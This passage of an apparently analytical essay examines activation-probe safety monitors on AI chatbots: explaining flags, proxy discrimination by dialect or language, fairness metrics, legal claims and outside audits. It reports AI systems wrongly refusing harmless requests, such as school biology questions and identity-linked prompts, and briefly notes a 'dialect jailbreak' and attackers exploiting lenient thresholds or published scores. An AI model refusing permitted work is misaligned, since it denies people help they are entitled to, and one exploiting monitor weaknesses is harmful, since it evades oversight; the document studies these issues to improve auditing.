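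Engineers can benefit from an explanation that is only probably true. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English question in Russian, the autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model had classified the user as a Russian speaker. The team treated this as a lead, searched the training data, and found English translations of foreign-language prompts paired with answers in the original languages. If the lead had been wrong, they would have wasted about an afternoon.

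The teacher cannot search the training data. Suppose, generously, that a tool names the true cause of a flag 80% of the time. Of the roughly 500 harmless exchanges flagged in every million, about 100 would come with a false reason. If the company wrongly told her that the attached chapter caused the problem, she would remove it, try again and be refused again. A false reason could also do more damage than none. A reviewer who sees "asked about toxin production" on her appeal may read an innocent question as suspicious.

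So a company should not present an oracle's answer or an autoencoder's description as the reason for a block. It can safely report a counterfactual it has tested. It can also have a person or a second model read the question and state which rule it breaks, provided the company describes this as the reason for upholding the block and not as the cause of the score. For that to be honest, the company must lift the block if the teacher shows that the stated reason doesn't apply, however high the score, because otherwise the score is still the real reason for the block.

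### Rudin's case for interpretable models

In her 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that an explanation that matched an opaque model in every case would be the model itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. If it is wrong in one case out of ten, the person affected can't tell whether it is wrong in theirs.

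Rudin also denied that understandable models have to be less accurate. Her best-known example was COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. Its formula was secret and could use more than a hundred inputs. A list of three if-then rules, using only age, sex and number of previous offences, predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS.

Her argument about explanations applies readily to probes. Every method above leaves something unexplained, depends on an arbitrary choice, or sometimes produces false details, and a user cannot tell which explanations are bad.

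The argument about accuracy transfers less well. Rudin made it mainly for tables of data in which each column already means something, such as a defendant's age. A question put to a chatbot is a string of words, and no short list of if-then rules can answer it. It also seems unlikely that anyone will soon make a large language model understandable from the inside. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe moving away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards problems they can solve directly. Anthropic's team made the same move a year later.

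But the monitor can be less opaque than the model it watches. A keyword filter like the one that restricted Danny Mekić is fully understandable, though too crude to replace a probe.

A more promising candidate is the chart of policy questions that Alfano and colleagues used to label their training data. A company could apply the same kind of chart to live requests. A language model would answer questions such as whether the request names a restricted toxin and whether it asks how to make, obtain or spread it, and a fixed, published rule would turn the answers into a decision. How the model reached each answer would remain opaque, but the answers would be claims about the text. If the recorded answer was that the teacher had asked how to make botulinum toxin, she could point to her question to show that she hadn't.

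This would take too much computation to run on every request, so the company would still use the probe to select which ones to examine. It would probably also miss some attacks that the probe catches, as the text monitor did in Alfano and colleagues' comparison. For COMPAS, Rudin could offer the courts an understandable rule without losing accuracy. But a company that bases its final decision on the readable chart has to accept that some dangerous requests will get through because nothing on the chart describes what is wrong with them.

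## Can the score discriminate by proxy?

If a company cannot say what raised the teacher's score, it cannot rule out that the cause was something about her, such as traces of another first language in her English. Proxy discrimination means treating a protected group worse by relying on a trait that correlates with membership in it. The classic example is a bank that never asks about race but rejects everyone from certain neighbourhoods. A probe could do the same with grammar, dialect or a religious phrase, without anyone at the company intending or even noticing it.

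### How a trait gets into the weights

Imagine that engineers take many of their harmful examples from a hacking forum whose members mostly write English as a second language. As a result, 30% of the harmful examples have second-language features, such as missing articles, compared with 2% of the harmless ones. Let t be the shift that these features cause in the model's activations. If the engineers compute the weights as Schwarz did, by subtracting the average harmless activations from the average harmful ones, they get

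w = h + (0.30 − 0.02)t = h + 0.28t

Here h is everything else that separates the two sets, including the danger the engineers want to detect. Asking the same question in second-language English shifts the activations by t, which changes w·x by w·t. Because w contains 0.28t, w·x increases unless h cancels the effect. Companies set their probes' weights by trial and correction, but these probes can pick up the same difference, because using it lowers the error on the training examples.

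In the earlier three-token example, averaging the tokens gave the teacher's question a score of 0.30, below the threshold of 0.5. Suppose her second-language English raises the first activation of every token by 0.5. The first weight is 2, so every token gains 1, the average rises from 2.17 to 3.17, and the score becomes 0.54. The system now refuses her but answers a native speaker who asks the same thing. The weights are the same for both users, and nobody could tell from the first weight whether it responds to poisons, missing articles or both.

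This requires the activations to carry information about such traits, and they do. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) describes linear probes that read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat-13B. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examines published probes and reports that those applied at the end of the user's message reached accuracies of 0.91 to 0.96, but a simple program that used only the wording did almost as well, so the results don't prove that the model infers these traits. This hardly matters for proxy discrimination, because a probe can pick up grammar whether or not the model infers anything about the user from it.

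Those conversations were synthetic, and users' traits are harder to guess from real ones. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) reports how well the model Kimi guessed real users' traits, on a scale where 100 is perfect. For English proficiency, Kimi scored 70.4, compared with 58.9 for a baseline that always names the most common group. For gender it scored 58.6 against the baseline's 49.8, and for age it scored slightly below the baseline. Linear probes on two smaller models generally beat the baseline in some of the later layers.

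*When Safety Speaks a Language* (Upadhyaya and Sikdar, 2026) measures the overlap between harm and language features in three open models. For each of eight languages, it takes the five features most associated with harmful answers and the five that best identify the language, then compares the directions of the two sets on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). In the late layers, the average was about 0.30 for Llama, 0.34 for Qwen and 0.1 for Gemma, with Hindi in Qwen reaching 0.57. The harm features predict harmful answers, whereas a misuse probe usually looks for harmful requests, but the comparison suggests that the risk of discriminating by language depends on which model the company is monitoring.

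### What an average can hide

Suppose a company divides 100,000 harmless requests by the kind of English in which people wrote them:

| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests | 95,000 | 5,000 | 100,000 |
| False positive rate | 0.04% | 0.8% | 0.078% |
| False flags | 38 | 40 | 78 |

Group B sends 5% of the requests and receives about 51% of the false flags. Someone who sends 2,000 harmless requests a year can expect about one false flag in group A and 16 in group B. The overall rate of 0.078% looks excellent, and a company could truthfully publish that figure alone without revealing the difference between the groups.

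A modest difference in average scores can produce a twentyfold difference in false flags. If each group's scores follow a bell curve of the same width, group A's rate of 0.04% puts the threshold about 3.35 standard deviations above its average. Group B's rate reaches 0.8% if its average is only 0.94 standard deviations higher than group A's. The two curves would still mostly overlap, but flags come from the far upper end, where a small shift has the largest proportional effect.

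Raising the threshold makes the ratio worse. With the same two curves, group B's rate is about 6 times group A's at a threshold of two standard deviations, and about 35 times at four. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) finds this pattern in census data, using a rule that flags people who match a set number of attributes. When the rule required three matches, the group with the most matches on average had 4.1 times the false alerts of the group with the fewest. At seven, the ratio was 107. A company that raises its threshold to spare harmless users reduces false flags in both groups, but a larger share of those that remain falls on group B.

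### Dialect and identity in filters and refusals

The best-known evidence comes from filters for abusive posts. In 2019 Maarten Sap and colleagues found that models trained on widely used collections of tweets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive as other tweets. Labellers who were told a tweet's likely dialect were significantly less likely to call it offensive, so part of the bias came from the labels. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) reports racial bias in classifiers trained on each of five sets of Twitter data. In general, the classifiers predicted abuse at substantially higher rates in African American English than in standard American English.

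Probes could inherit such a bias from other models, which developers often use to label the probes' training data, as Alfano and colleagues and Cunningham and colleagues did. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested reward models, which grade answers during a chatbot's training. The models were 4% less accurate on average at matching human preferences in African American Language than in mainstream white English. The study did not test harm labelling, but a model that processes a dialect less accurately could easily mislabel harmless examples in it.

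The evidence on newer text filters is mixed. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) tested five open systems in eleven languages. Some of the test sentences were harmless but resembled hate speech, such as replies that quote an insult in order to object to it. The guard model PolyGuard flagged 57% to 69% of these, depending on the language, and the larger of two Qwen guard models flagged 20% to 31%. The languages differed more in how much hate the systems missed. The larger Qwen model missed 9% of implicit hate in English and 77% in Hindi written in Latin letters. Two of the paper's authors work for a company that builds safety software. The guard models' makers designed them to screen requests to chatbots, not social media posts.

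Commercial services also show differences, though the evidence for some is weak. Achara and Chhabra (2025), in *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, tested four services, including OpenAI's moderation tool, and found the largest gaps between comments about different sexual orientations. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 reduced some gaps and widened others. *SITO* (2026) reports that a safety service flagged 4.3% of harmless Ukrainian texts and 1.3% of English ones, but the uncertainty ranges overlap, so the difference may be due to chance.

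Some researchers have instead tested how chatbots' own trained refusals vary with the user's identity. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, asked Gemma 3 12B to complete sentences from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics. Introducing the user as a Black man instead of a white man made a refusal 7.5 percentage points more likely. Nearly all refusals in the study were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt, and only 38 of 1,743 were outright.

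When Haq and Saldías phrased the instruction in African American English and left out the introduction, evasions fell from 630 to 116. They call this a "dialect jailbreak". But standard English without an introduction produced 95 evasions, so leaving out the introduction seems to explain most of the drop. They also used only one instruction in the dialect, beginning "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this", and refined it with a language model's help instead of asking native speakers to write it.

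Naming an identity can make a model refuse plainly harmless content. In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), Llama-3-8B responded to "Judaism is my heritage and my identity" by saying that it could not provide something people might perceive as discriminatory. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) told 16 open models to play people with various identities while doing routine tasks such as rating how offensive a text was. The false refusal rate averaged 14.67% for a Black persona, 12.34% for a white one and 4.24% for an able-bodied one. The newest Llama and Qwen models almost never refused, whatever the persona, but the problem grew between two generations of Gemma. Developers can apparently reduce this bias, but it doesn't disappear without deliberate work.

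### What anyone has measured in probes

All of those systems read text or were the chatbot itself. The closest evidence on probes concerns languages. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, trained probes on English prompts and tested them on machine translations into nine languages. When the harmless prompts were obviously harmless, the probes on a Qwen model separated them from harmful ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.977 in every language. With harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, the results diverged:

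| Language | AUROC, obvious cases | AUROC, look-alikes |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

A second model gave similar results. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because poor translation may explain part of the drop, especially for Amharic, and the paper describes its harmful test prompts inconsistently. Still, a company that tested only obvious cases could conclude that its probe worked equally well in Amharic, even though it would do little better than chance there on questions like the teacher's.

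A low AUROC means no threshold works well, but it doesn't show whether the probe flags too many people or too few. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) found that harmfulness scores tended to be lower in languages with little text online, such as Swahili and Burmese. With one threshold for every language, a probe would therefore miss more harmful requests in those languages and probably flag fewer harmless ones. Swahili speakers would get less protection than English speakers, but also fewer refusals.

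No published study appears to have compared a deployed probe's false positive rates across dialects, languages, nationalities or religions. Cunningham and colleagues report a single flag rate, 0.05%, for all traffic. Kramár and colleagues report separate rates for different kinds of prompt, such as long coding prompts and harmless security questions. The conditions for proxy discrimination exist in open models, but nobody outside the companies, and perhaps nobody inside them, knows whether the false positive rates of the probes in use differ twentyfold between groups or not at all.

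### Biologists and security workers

By contrast, there is good evidence that probes flag some occupations more often. Kramár and colleagues' probe flagged harmless security questions nearly ten times as often as ordinary prompts. They say harmful prompts in this area closely resemble common, valuable requests from people defending computer systems. Biologists and toxicologists have the same problem with biology filters.

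Flagging people in some occupations more often than others is usually lawful, because the main equality laws in the EU and the United States protect traits such as race, sex and religion, not occupation. It is also easier to defend, because the monitor exists to restrict a subject, and people who work on that subject will trigger it more often. A toxicologist refused over a question about toxins can at least see the connection, while a teacher refused because of her articles could not.

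If group B includes many students of network security, the subject of their requests may still account for much of the twentyfold difference. A fair test would compare requests on the same subject or, better, the same request written in two ways. But controlling for subject can also hide unequal treatment of a group. If a filter restricted questions about a disease found mainly in one ethnic group, comparing only people who asked about that disease would not reveal the disparity.

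### Remedies and their limits

The obvious first step is to balance the training data. In the forum example, the engineers could add harmless examples in second-language English until they made up 30% of the harmless set, as they do of the harmful set. The 0.28 would become zero, and the weights would reduce to h. This works only for traits the engineers have thought of, and even then it may not be enough. *Latent Safety Probes* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on requests that mix languages, as many bilingual people do. The probes did little better than chance, and retraining them on ten languages lowered the average AUROC by 0.006.

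A company could also set a separate threshold for each language. Aziz and colleagues found that one or two harmful examples and as many harmless ones in a language were often enough to improve the threshold. This is practical for languages such as Swahili, which software can identify reliably, but harder for dialects, which lack clear boundaries. Attackers could write in a dialect that had a more lenient threshold. Openly setting thresholds by race would raise legal problems too. American law has banned different cut-off scores by race in employment tests since 1991.

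The engineers could instead try to remove the trait from the probe, much as the earlier test removed a pattern from the activations. With d as the trait's direction, again scaled to length 1, the new weights are

w′ = w − (w·d)d

In the three-token example, second-language English affects only the first activation, so d is (1, 0, 0) and the new weights are (0, −1, 0.5). The teacher's grammar no longer affects her score. But the first activation also carried the danger signal, and the engineers cannot remove one without the other. The score for "tetanus" falls from 4 to 0 and for "toxin" from 3.5 to 0.5, so the probe would also miss a poisoner.

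A real model has thousands of activations, and the overlap is rarely total, so the loss would usually be smaller. Upadhyaya and Sikdar's results suggest that the loss would vary by model. When they switched off five harm features while the models answered in Hindi, Llama and Qwen often drifted into other languages, but Gemma kept to Hindi. Removal can also be incomplete, because a trait may affect the activations in several directions and the engineers may find only one.

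Xia, Field and Tsvetkov had more success by dealing with the trait during training (*Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, 2020). In their adversarial training, one part of the system is trained to detect the dialect, and the classifier is trained to make that difficult. This substantially reduced false positives on African American English and barely affected the detection of hate speech. Their classifier read text, but engineers could train a probe in a similar way if they had examples labelled by dialect.

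The company can tell whether a remedy has worked only by comparing error rates by group, which requires knowing, or at least estimating, who belongs to which group.

### Which rates should be equal

The company also has to decide what equal treatment means. It could flag the same share of each group's requests, give every group the same false positive rate, or make a flag equally likely to be right in every group. If harmful requests are more common in one group, the company generally cannot do all three.

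Say that 20 in a million of group A's requests are harmful and 40 in a million of group B's, and that the monitor has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.05% for both. The precision of a flag is then 3.5% for group A and 6.7% for group B. To bring group B's precision down to 3.5%, the company would have to double its false positive rate to 0.1%. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova set out the general relation in 2017:

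false positive rate = recall × p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision

where p is the share of the group's requests that are harmful. If p differs and the recall and precision are the same, the false positive rates have to differ.

COMPAS is a program that estimates how likely defendants are to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had rated Black people as higher risk nearly twice as often as white people. The company behind COMPAS replied that a given score predicted reoffending about equally well for both groups. Both claims could be true because the two groups had different recorded reoffending rates.

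Monitors for rare harms are easier to check for bias. In the example, more than 90% of each group's flags are false, so a group's flag rate, the share of its requests that the system flags, is only slightly above its false positive rate. A company can therefore compare flag rates without first determining which requests were harmful. Different base rates are also unlikely to justify a large gap. With equal recall, group B's flags in the twentyfold example would be as precise as group A's only if group B's members made harmful requests twenty times as often as group A's. The company couldn't cite its own flags as evidence of that, since nearly all of them are false.

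Equal false positive rates seem the right aim, because false flags hurt users who did nothing harmful. If equal rates require a higher threshold for group B, the monitor will miss more of the harmful requests written in group B's English. Better training data or a second check would equalize the rates without making the monitor miss more of these requests, so the company should try those first.

### What a claimant would have to show

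If the teacher suspects her English triggered the refusal, her legal position depends heavily on where she lives. The EU's Race Equality Directive of 2000 covers services offered to the public, which should include a chatbot. It prohibits indirect discrimination, meaning a neutral-looking practice that puts people of one ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage. The company can defend the practice by showing that it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. The teacher doesn't have to prove intent, but she has to connect her English to her ethnic origin, because the directive does not protect language or nationality as such. EU equality law on religion, disability, age and sexual orientation is mostly limited to employment, though many member states go further.

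She would have to present facts that suggest discrimination before the company had to prove there was none. One refusal is weak evidence. She could submit the same question in standard English and see whether it passes, but the rewording might change more than the grammar. She needs the flag rate for people who write as she does, which only the company has.

Under EU case law, this secrecy can count against the company. In *Danfoss* (1989), a Danish employer's pay system was so opaque that women couldn't tell what determined their pay. The EU's Court of Justice held that once they had shown that women earned less on average across a relatively large number of employees, the employer had to prove that the system did not discriminate. In *Meister* (2012), a rejected job applicant had no right to information about the person the employer had hired, but the court held that a refusal to disclose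 any information could count towards a presumption of discrimination. It applied the same reasoning to services in *CHEZ* (2015), which concerned electricity meters in a mainly Roma district.

If the burden shifted, the company could easily show that preventing a biological attack is a legitimate aim. It would have a harder time showing that the unequal effect was necessary. A company that doesn't know why second-language English raises the score can hardly argue that the increase makes anyone safer, especially if a second check would clear most of those flags at little cost.

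In the United States, the teacher would probably lose. Claims based only on unequal effects, known as disparate impact claims, are available mainly in areas such as employment and housing. Section 1981, a federal law from 1866, bans racial discrimination in private contracts but requires proof of intent. Since *Comcast v. National Association of African American-Owned Media* (2020), a claimant must also show that the company would have treated her differently if not for her race. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers places such as hotels and restaurants, but a federal court in Virginia held in 2003 that it did not cover AOL's chat rooms. California's Unruh Act applies to businesses generally and bans discrimination based on primary language, but it also usually requires proof of intent.

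Claimants often prove intent by showing that the defendant's stated reason was false. For example, a landlord tells a non-white applicant that the flat is taken, then rents it to a white applicant the next day. A company using a probe would say that the teacher's score was above the threshold. That reason is neutral and true, so she has no lie to expose, and there is no manager whose remarks she could quote. Her best evidence would be an internal comparison showing that the company knew its error rates differed by group and left the gap in place, though even that might not prove intent. If the company never compared its error rates by group, that evidence would not exist.

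## Can outsiders audit the monitor?

If a company has never compared its error rates, outsiders could collect much of the missing evidence without understanding the probe. An auditor can send the monitor many requests already known to be harmless or harmful and count its mistakes, much as an inspector tests a shop's scales with known weights. The count wouldn't explain why the teacher's question scored 0.73, but it might show that the monitor blocks a third of harmless questions about toxins, which she could cite in an appeal.

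### What each test needs

| What the auditor wants to know | What the test needs |
|---|---|
| How often the monitor blocks harmless requests | Labelled harmless requests, in roughly the mix that users send |
| How often it misses harmful ones | Labelled harmful requests, including disguised ones |
| Whether it treats groups differently | The same requests written in several dialects or languages |
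| How close harmless requests come to a flag | The scores and the threshold |
| Whether it has changed | A fixed set of requests, and the versions of the model and the probe |
| Whether one flag was right | The logged conversation and the company's rules |
| Whether the system computed that flag correctly | The log, and a way to replay the request |

Logs are a good source for some of these numbers, such as precision, but of little use for others, such as recall. In the earlier base-rate example, the monitor flagged 518 exchanges in a million, 18 of them harmful. An auditor who read a random 200 flags would find about seven harmful ones and estimate the precision at 3.5%, give or take 2.5 points. At a minute each, this takes less than four hours. But the monitor also missed two harmful exchanges among almost a million unflagged ones. The auditor would have to read about half a million of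 those to expect to find one, so testers measure recall by writing their own attacks.

The auditor also has to decide what counts as a mistake, because Anthropic's filter is supposed to block harmless questions that fall inside its safety margin. A fair report would give one rate for these intended blocks and another for blocks that Anthropic's rules don't call for. The auditor needs to see the rules to tell the two apart.

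The choice of requests matters as much as their number. In *RefusalBench*, Brkic, Weidener and Jovanovic arranged 141 biology prompts in 47 sets of three. The prompts in each set frame the task the same way, but one is benign, one borderline and one dual-use, so differences in refusals should reflect the risk rather than the subject. Another 15 prompts that every model should refuse show whether a model with few refusals separates harmful requests from harmless ones or refuses nothing.

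### How many requests it takes

Monitors make so few mistakes on ordinary traffic that an auditor needs a great many requests to measure them. Suppose the monitor flags a share p₁ of one group's harmless requests and p₂ of another's. The number of harmless requests the auditor needs from each group is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so that if the groups have equal rates, the test wrongly reports a difference 5% of the time. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, the chance that the test detects a real difference of this size. For rates of 0.05% and 0.10%, the formula gives

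7.84 × 0.00149875 / 0.00000025 ≈ 47,000

Even then the conclusion would depend on about 24 flags in one group and 47 in the other. Larger differences are much easier to detect:

| Rates to tell apart | Harmless requests per group |
|---|---|
| 0.05% and 0.10% | 47,000 |
| 0.05% and 0.38% | 3,100 |
| 0.04% and 0.8% | 1,100 |

The middle row is the improvement Cunningham and colleagues report for Anthropic's classifiers. The first generation refused 0.38% of real traffic, and the new system flagged 0.05%. The last row is the twentyfold gap between groups in the earlier example of proxy discrimination. The formula assumes independent requests, and forty questions reworded a thousand times each would not be independent.

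The company could run any of these tests with little effort. On a service that handles a billion requests a day, a group that sends 5% of them would supply 47,000 in under 90 seconds. Almost all of these would be harmless, so staff would only have to read the 70 or so that were flagged.

An outsider has to pay for 94,000 requests, and may lose their account halfway through because a tester who triggers dozens of flags looks like an attacker. Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that AI companies promise not to sue or suspend researchers who test their systems in good faith.

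### Why an old flag is hard to replay

To check a disputed flag, an auditor would rerun the request through the same system and compare the scores. The auditor would need the whole conversation, including attachments and any instructions the company added, and the versions of the model, probe, scoring rule and threshold in use when the request was flagged. If the probe also scored the model's answer, the auditor would have to feed in the recorded answer, because the model would probably word a new one differently.

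An update to the model breaks this procedure. OpenAI trains and tunes its activation classifiers separately for each model because activation patterns differ between models. The three-token example shows what happens if the old probe is used on an updated model. Suppose the update leaves the model with the same information but swaps the first two activations, so "tetanus" changes from (2, 0.5, 1) to (0.5, 2, 1) and the other words change in the same way. The old probe, using the maximum, would now score the question at 0.40 instead of 0.73 and would not flag it. The highest-scoring word would be "pupils". An auditor might wrongly conclude that the original flag was a computing error, when the score changed only because the old probe doesn't match the new activations.

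The company would therefore have to keep both the old model and its probe in working order. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of every model it has released publicly for as long as the company exists. That would make replay possible if it also keeps the classifiers.

Safeguards can also change while the model's name stays the same. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, tested 52 models on 398 biology prompts that models should refuse and 144 that they should answer. They ran four of the models again on 2 July 2026, only weeks after the original tests:

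| Model | Risky prompts refused, May | Risky prompts refused, July |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |

In May, none of Gemini's refusals came from a filter outside the model, but in July almost all did. An audit from May would have described safeguards that Google had since replaced. The share of harmless prompts that the four models answered changed by only about two percentage points, so one error rate can drift without the other.

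### 120 questions for Fable 5

The most direct outside test of wrongful blocking is *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small, anonymous study from June 2026. The tester sent Claude Fable 5 the first 15 questions in each of eight subjects from MMLU, a public collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and asked for only the letter of each answer. Fable 5's safeguards blocked 43 of the 120 questions. The older Claude Opus 4.8 answered all of them.

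| Subject | Blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| Mathematics, philosophy, econometrics | 0 in each |

The blocked questions included one about natural selection in giraffes and one about how long the body takes to rebuild an energy store after hard exercise. The system returned an error saying that the request "appears to violate our Usage Policy" instead of passing the questions to another model.

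With 15 questions per subject, the measured rates are imprecise. Even 15 blocks out of 15 are compatible with a true rate of 78%. School biology did worse than virology, which the tester emphasizes, but a gap that size would arise by chance about one time in ten. The absence of blocks in 45 questions on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics is weak evidence too, because it is compatible with a true rate of 6%, more than a hundred times the 0.05% that Cunningham and colleagues measured for a different Claude model.

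The main result is still believable, because Anthropic has said that it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked. The test gives an idea of what that meant for a student. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. The system card reports very low rates of over-refusal in areas such as Anthropic's usage policy and user wellbeing. Both statements can be true while a biology class gets nothing but errors. The 5% is an average across all users, and it includes correct blocks as well as wrong ones.

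The tester also published the questions, outcomes and scripts, so anyone can check the work without trusting its author. But repeating the test today would measure the filter that Anthropic introduced in August. The tester warns in the report that its rates apply only to the time of the test.

Other outsiders have triggered the safeguards while measuring something else. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge in many fields.

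### What official testers look for

Governments and companies have commissioned far more thorough tests than this, mostly to find harmful requests that get through. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI gave four private red teams, groups paid to attack a system, more than a month to look for universal jailbreaks, and the UK AI Security Institute looked for them too. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, tested Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic says the center's researchers agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Tests for harmful requests that get through don't measure how often a filter blocks harmless ones, so a filter that refused every question would pass.

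OpenAI's table of monitor performance for GPT-5.6 also reports recall, including 94.8% for biology, but no false positive rate. The test set couldn't have produced a realistic one, because OpenAI filled it with borderline and high-risk cases.

Official testers have a decent reason to focus on missed attacks more than wrongful refusals. A missed attack can kill people who never used the product. Wrongly refused customers can complain or leave, so a company already has a commercial motive to refuse fewer of them. But complaints are a poor way to discover that speakers of one dialect get twenty times as many refusals, since each user sees only their own.

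SecureBio, the organisation behind Marshall and colleagues' benchmark, is the main exception. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes tests of the model's abilities, for which OpenAI switched off its biology filters. After the limited release, the testers also measured how many harmless prompts the safeguards let through. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra includes the results mentioned earlier, 99% for Sol and 95.3% for Astra, so at least one official document reports wrongly blocked requests.

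Those percentages depend on very few prompts. If SecureBio used all 144 harmless prompts, one model wrongly refused about one and the other about seven. The percentages also don't separate the classifiers' refusals from the model's own.

Most of the 52 models that Marshall and colleagues tested answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts. The biggest exception was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which answered only 76.3% of them and refused 96.4% of the risky prompts, the largest share of any model tested. Its wrongful refusals clustered among questions close to dangerous subjects, such as the teacher's.

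In other documents, companies admit the problem without giving a number. Anthropic, for example, says Fable 5.1 produces fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch, though its safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those of Claude Opus 5.

### Levels of access

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper and colleagues made the first full case for letting auditors do more than query a model. They argued that auditors limited to queries can miss failures they would find by examining the model's weights and activations. They also wanted auditors to see material such as training data, documentation and internal test results. They accepted that this wider access creates security risks, and suggested managing them with controlled interfaces, secure premises and contracts.

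Their argument was about whole models. For a monitor, the levels of access would be roughly these:

| Access | What the auditor can learn | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Refusal rates, gaps between groups, changes over time | How close each request came to the threshold |
| Labels from each stage | Which monitor fired | The same |
| Scores and threshold | Small differences between groups, the effect of another threshold | What the score responds to |
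| Activations and weights | An exact replay, and what happens when a suspected cause is removed | How the probe got its weights |
| Training data and records | Mislabelled or lopsided examples, the reasons for the threshold | Anything the staff never wrote down |

Queries are enough to show that a monitor blocks too many people. Scores make the work much cheaper. If two groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, false positive rates of 0.05% and 0.10% mean that the groups' averages are only 0.2 standard deviations apart. To detect that shift, the auditor needs about

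2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.2² ≈ 390

harmless requests per group, instead of 47,000. Real scores may not follow a bell curve out near the threshold, so this is better as a first screening than as proof. But 390 requests per group is a project for a university department, while 94,000 flagged-or-not results would strain most of them.

Attackers could exploit published scores, but developers can still give outside testers confidential access. OpenAI showed its outside testers its classifiers' decisions in real time. The UK AI Security Institute also saw the exact wording of the policy. With the same access, testers could look for harmless requests that the system blocks and identify which ones broke no rule.

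The type of access in the bottom row of the table may be the most useful for detecting proxy discrimination. An auditor who could read the training examples might notice within a day that 30% of the harmful ones came from second-language speakers. Inspecting the weights would not reveal this as plainly.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Some outsiders now have this level of access. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published in October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, much the same access as its employees. The company compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

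OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

An outside evaluator with an employee's access could count the monitor's false positives within a few days, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have asked for this. METR (2026) reviewed a different subject, Anthropic's argument about the risk of catastrophe from models that automate AI research. OpenAI's earlier account of its outside testing listed subjects such as long-running autonomy, deception and offensive cybersecurity. Goodfire and Transluce build tools for examining model internals, so they would be well placed to test a probe.

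The METR review offers a model for reporting. METR published the original review and an updated version, with appendices explaining how METR did the work and what it changed. An audit of a monitor that changes every few weeks would need the same kind of record.

### Keeping logs without keeping everything

Almost every test of real flags requires the company to store what people typed, and many customers pay for a promise that it won't. OpenAI, for example, doesn't keep the conversations of certain customers under its Zero Data Retention arrangement. It acknowledges that, as a result, a detailed explanation isn't always available when the separate monitor that watches Astra for misconduct pauses or ends a conversation. An auditor reviewing the decision a month later would have even less information.

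Data retention can also deter auditors. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known series of reasoning tests, declined to run its verified evaluation of Fable 5 because Anthropic keeps conversations with the model for 30 days. The foundation would have had to hand over its secret questions, and a company that stored them could train on them. The same worry applies to any audit that depends on unseen requests.

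In the EU, the GDPR requires companies to keep personal data no longer than they need it. It also gives extra protection to data on ethnic origin, religion and health, which an auditor would want in order to compare groups. Storing activations instead of text would not solve the problem, because activations take up far more space and researchers can already turn them back into rough descriptions of what the user wrote.

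A sensible compromise would be to keep flagged conversations until the appeal deadline, and after that to keep only a record of the score, the threshold, the versions and the action taken. This record shows how many flags each version produced, but not how many were wrong. To compare groups without using any personal data, the auditor can write the test requests, such as the same question about tetanus in standard English and in second-language English.

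### What the law makes companies audit

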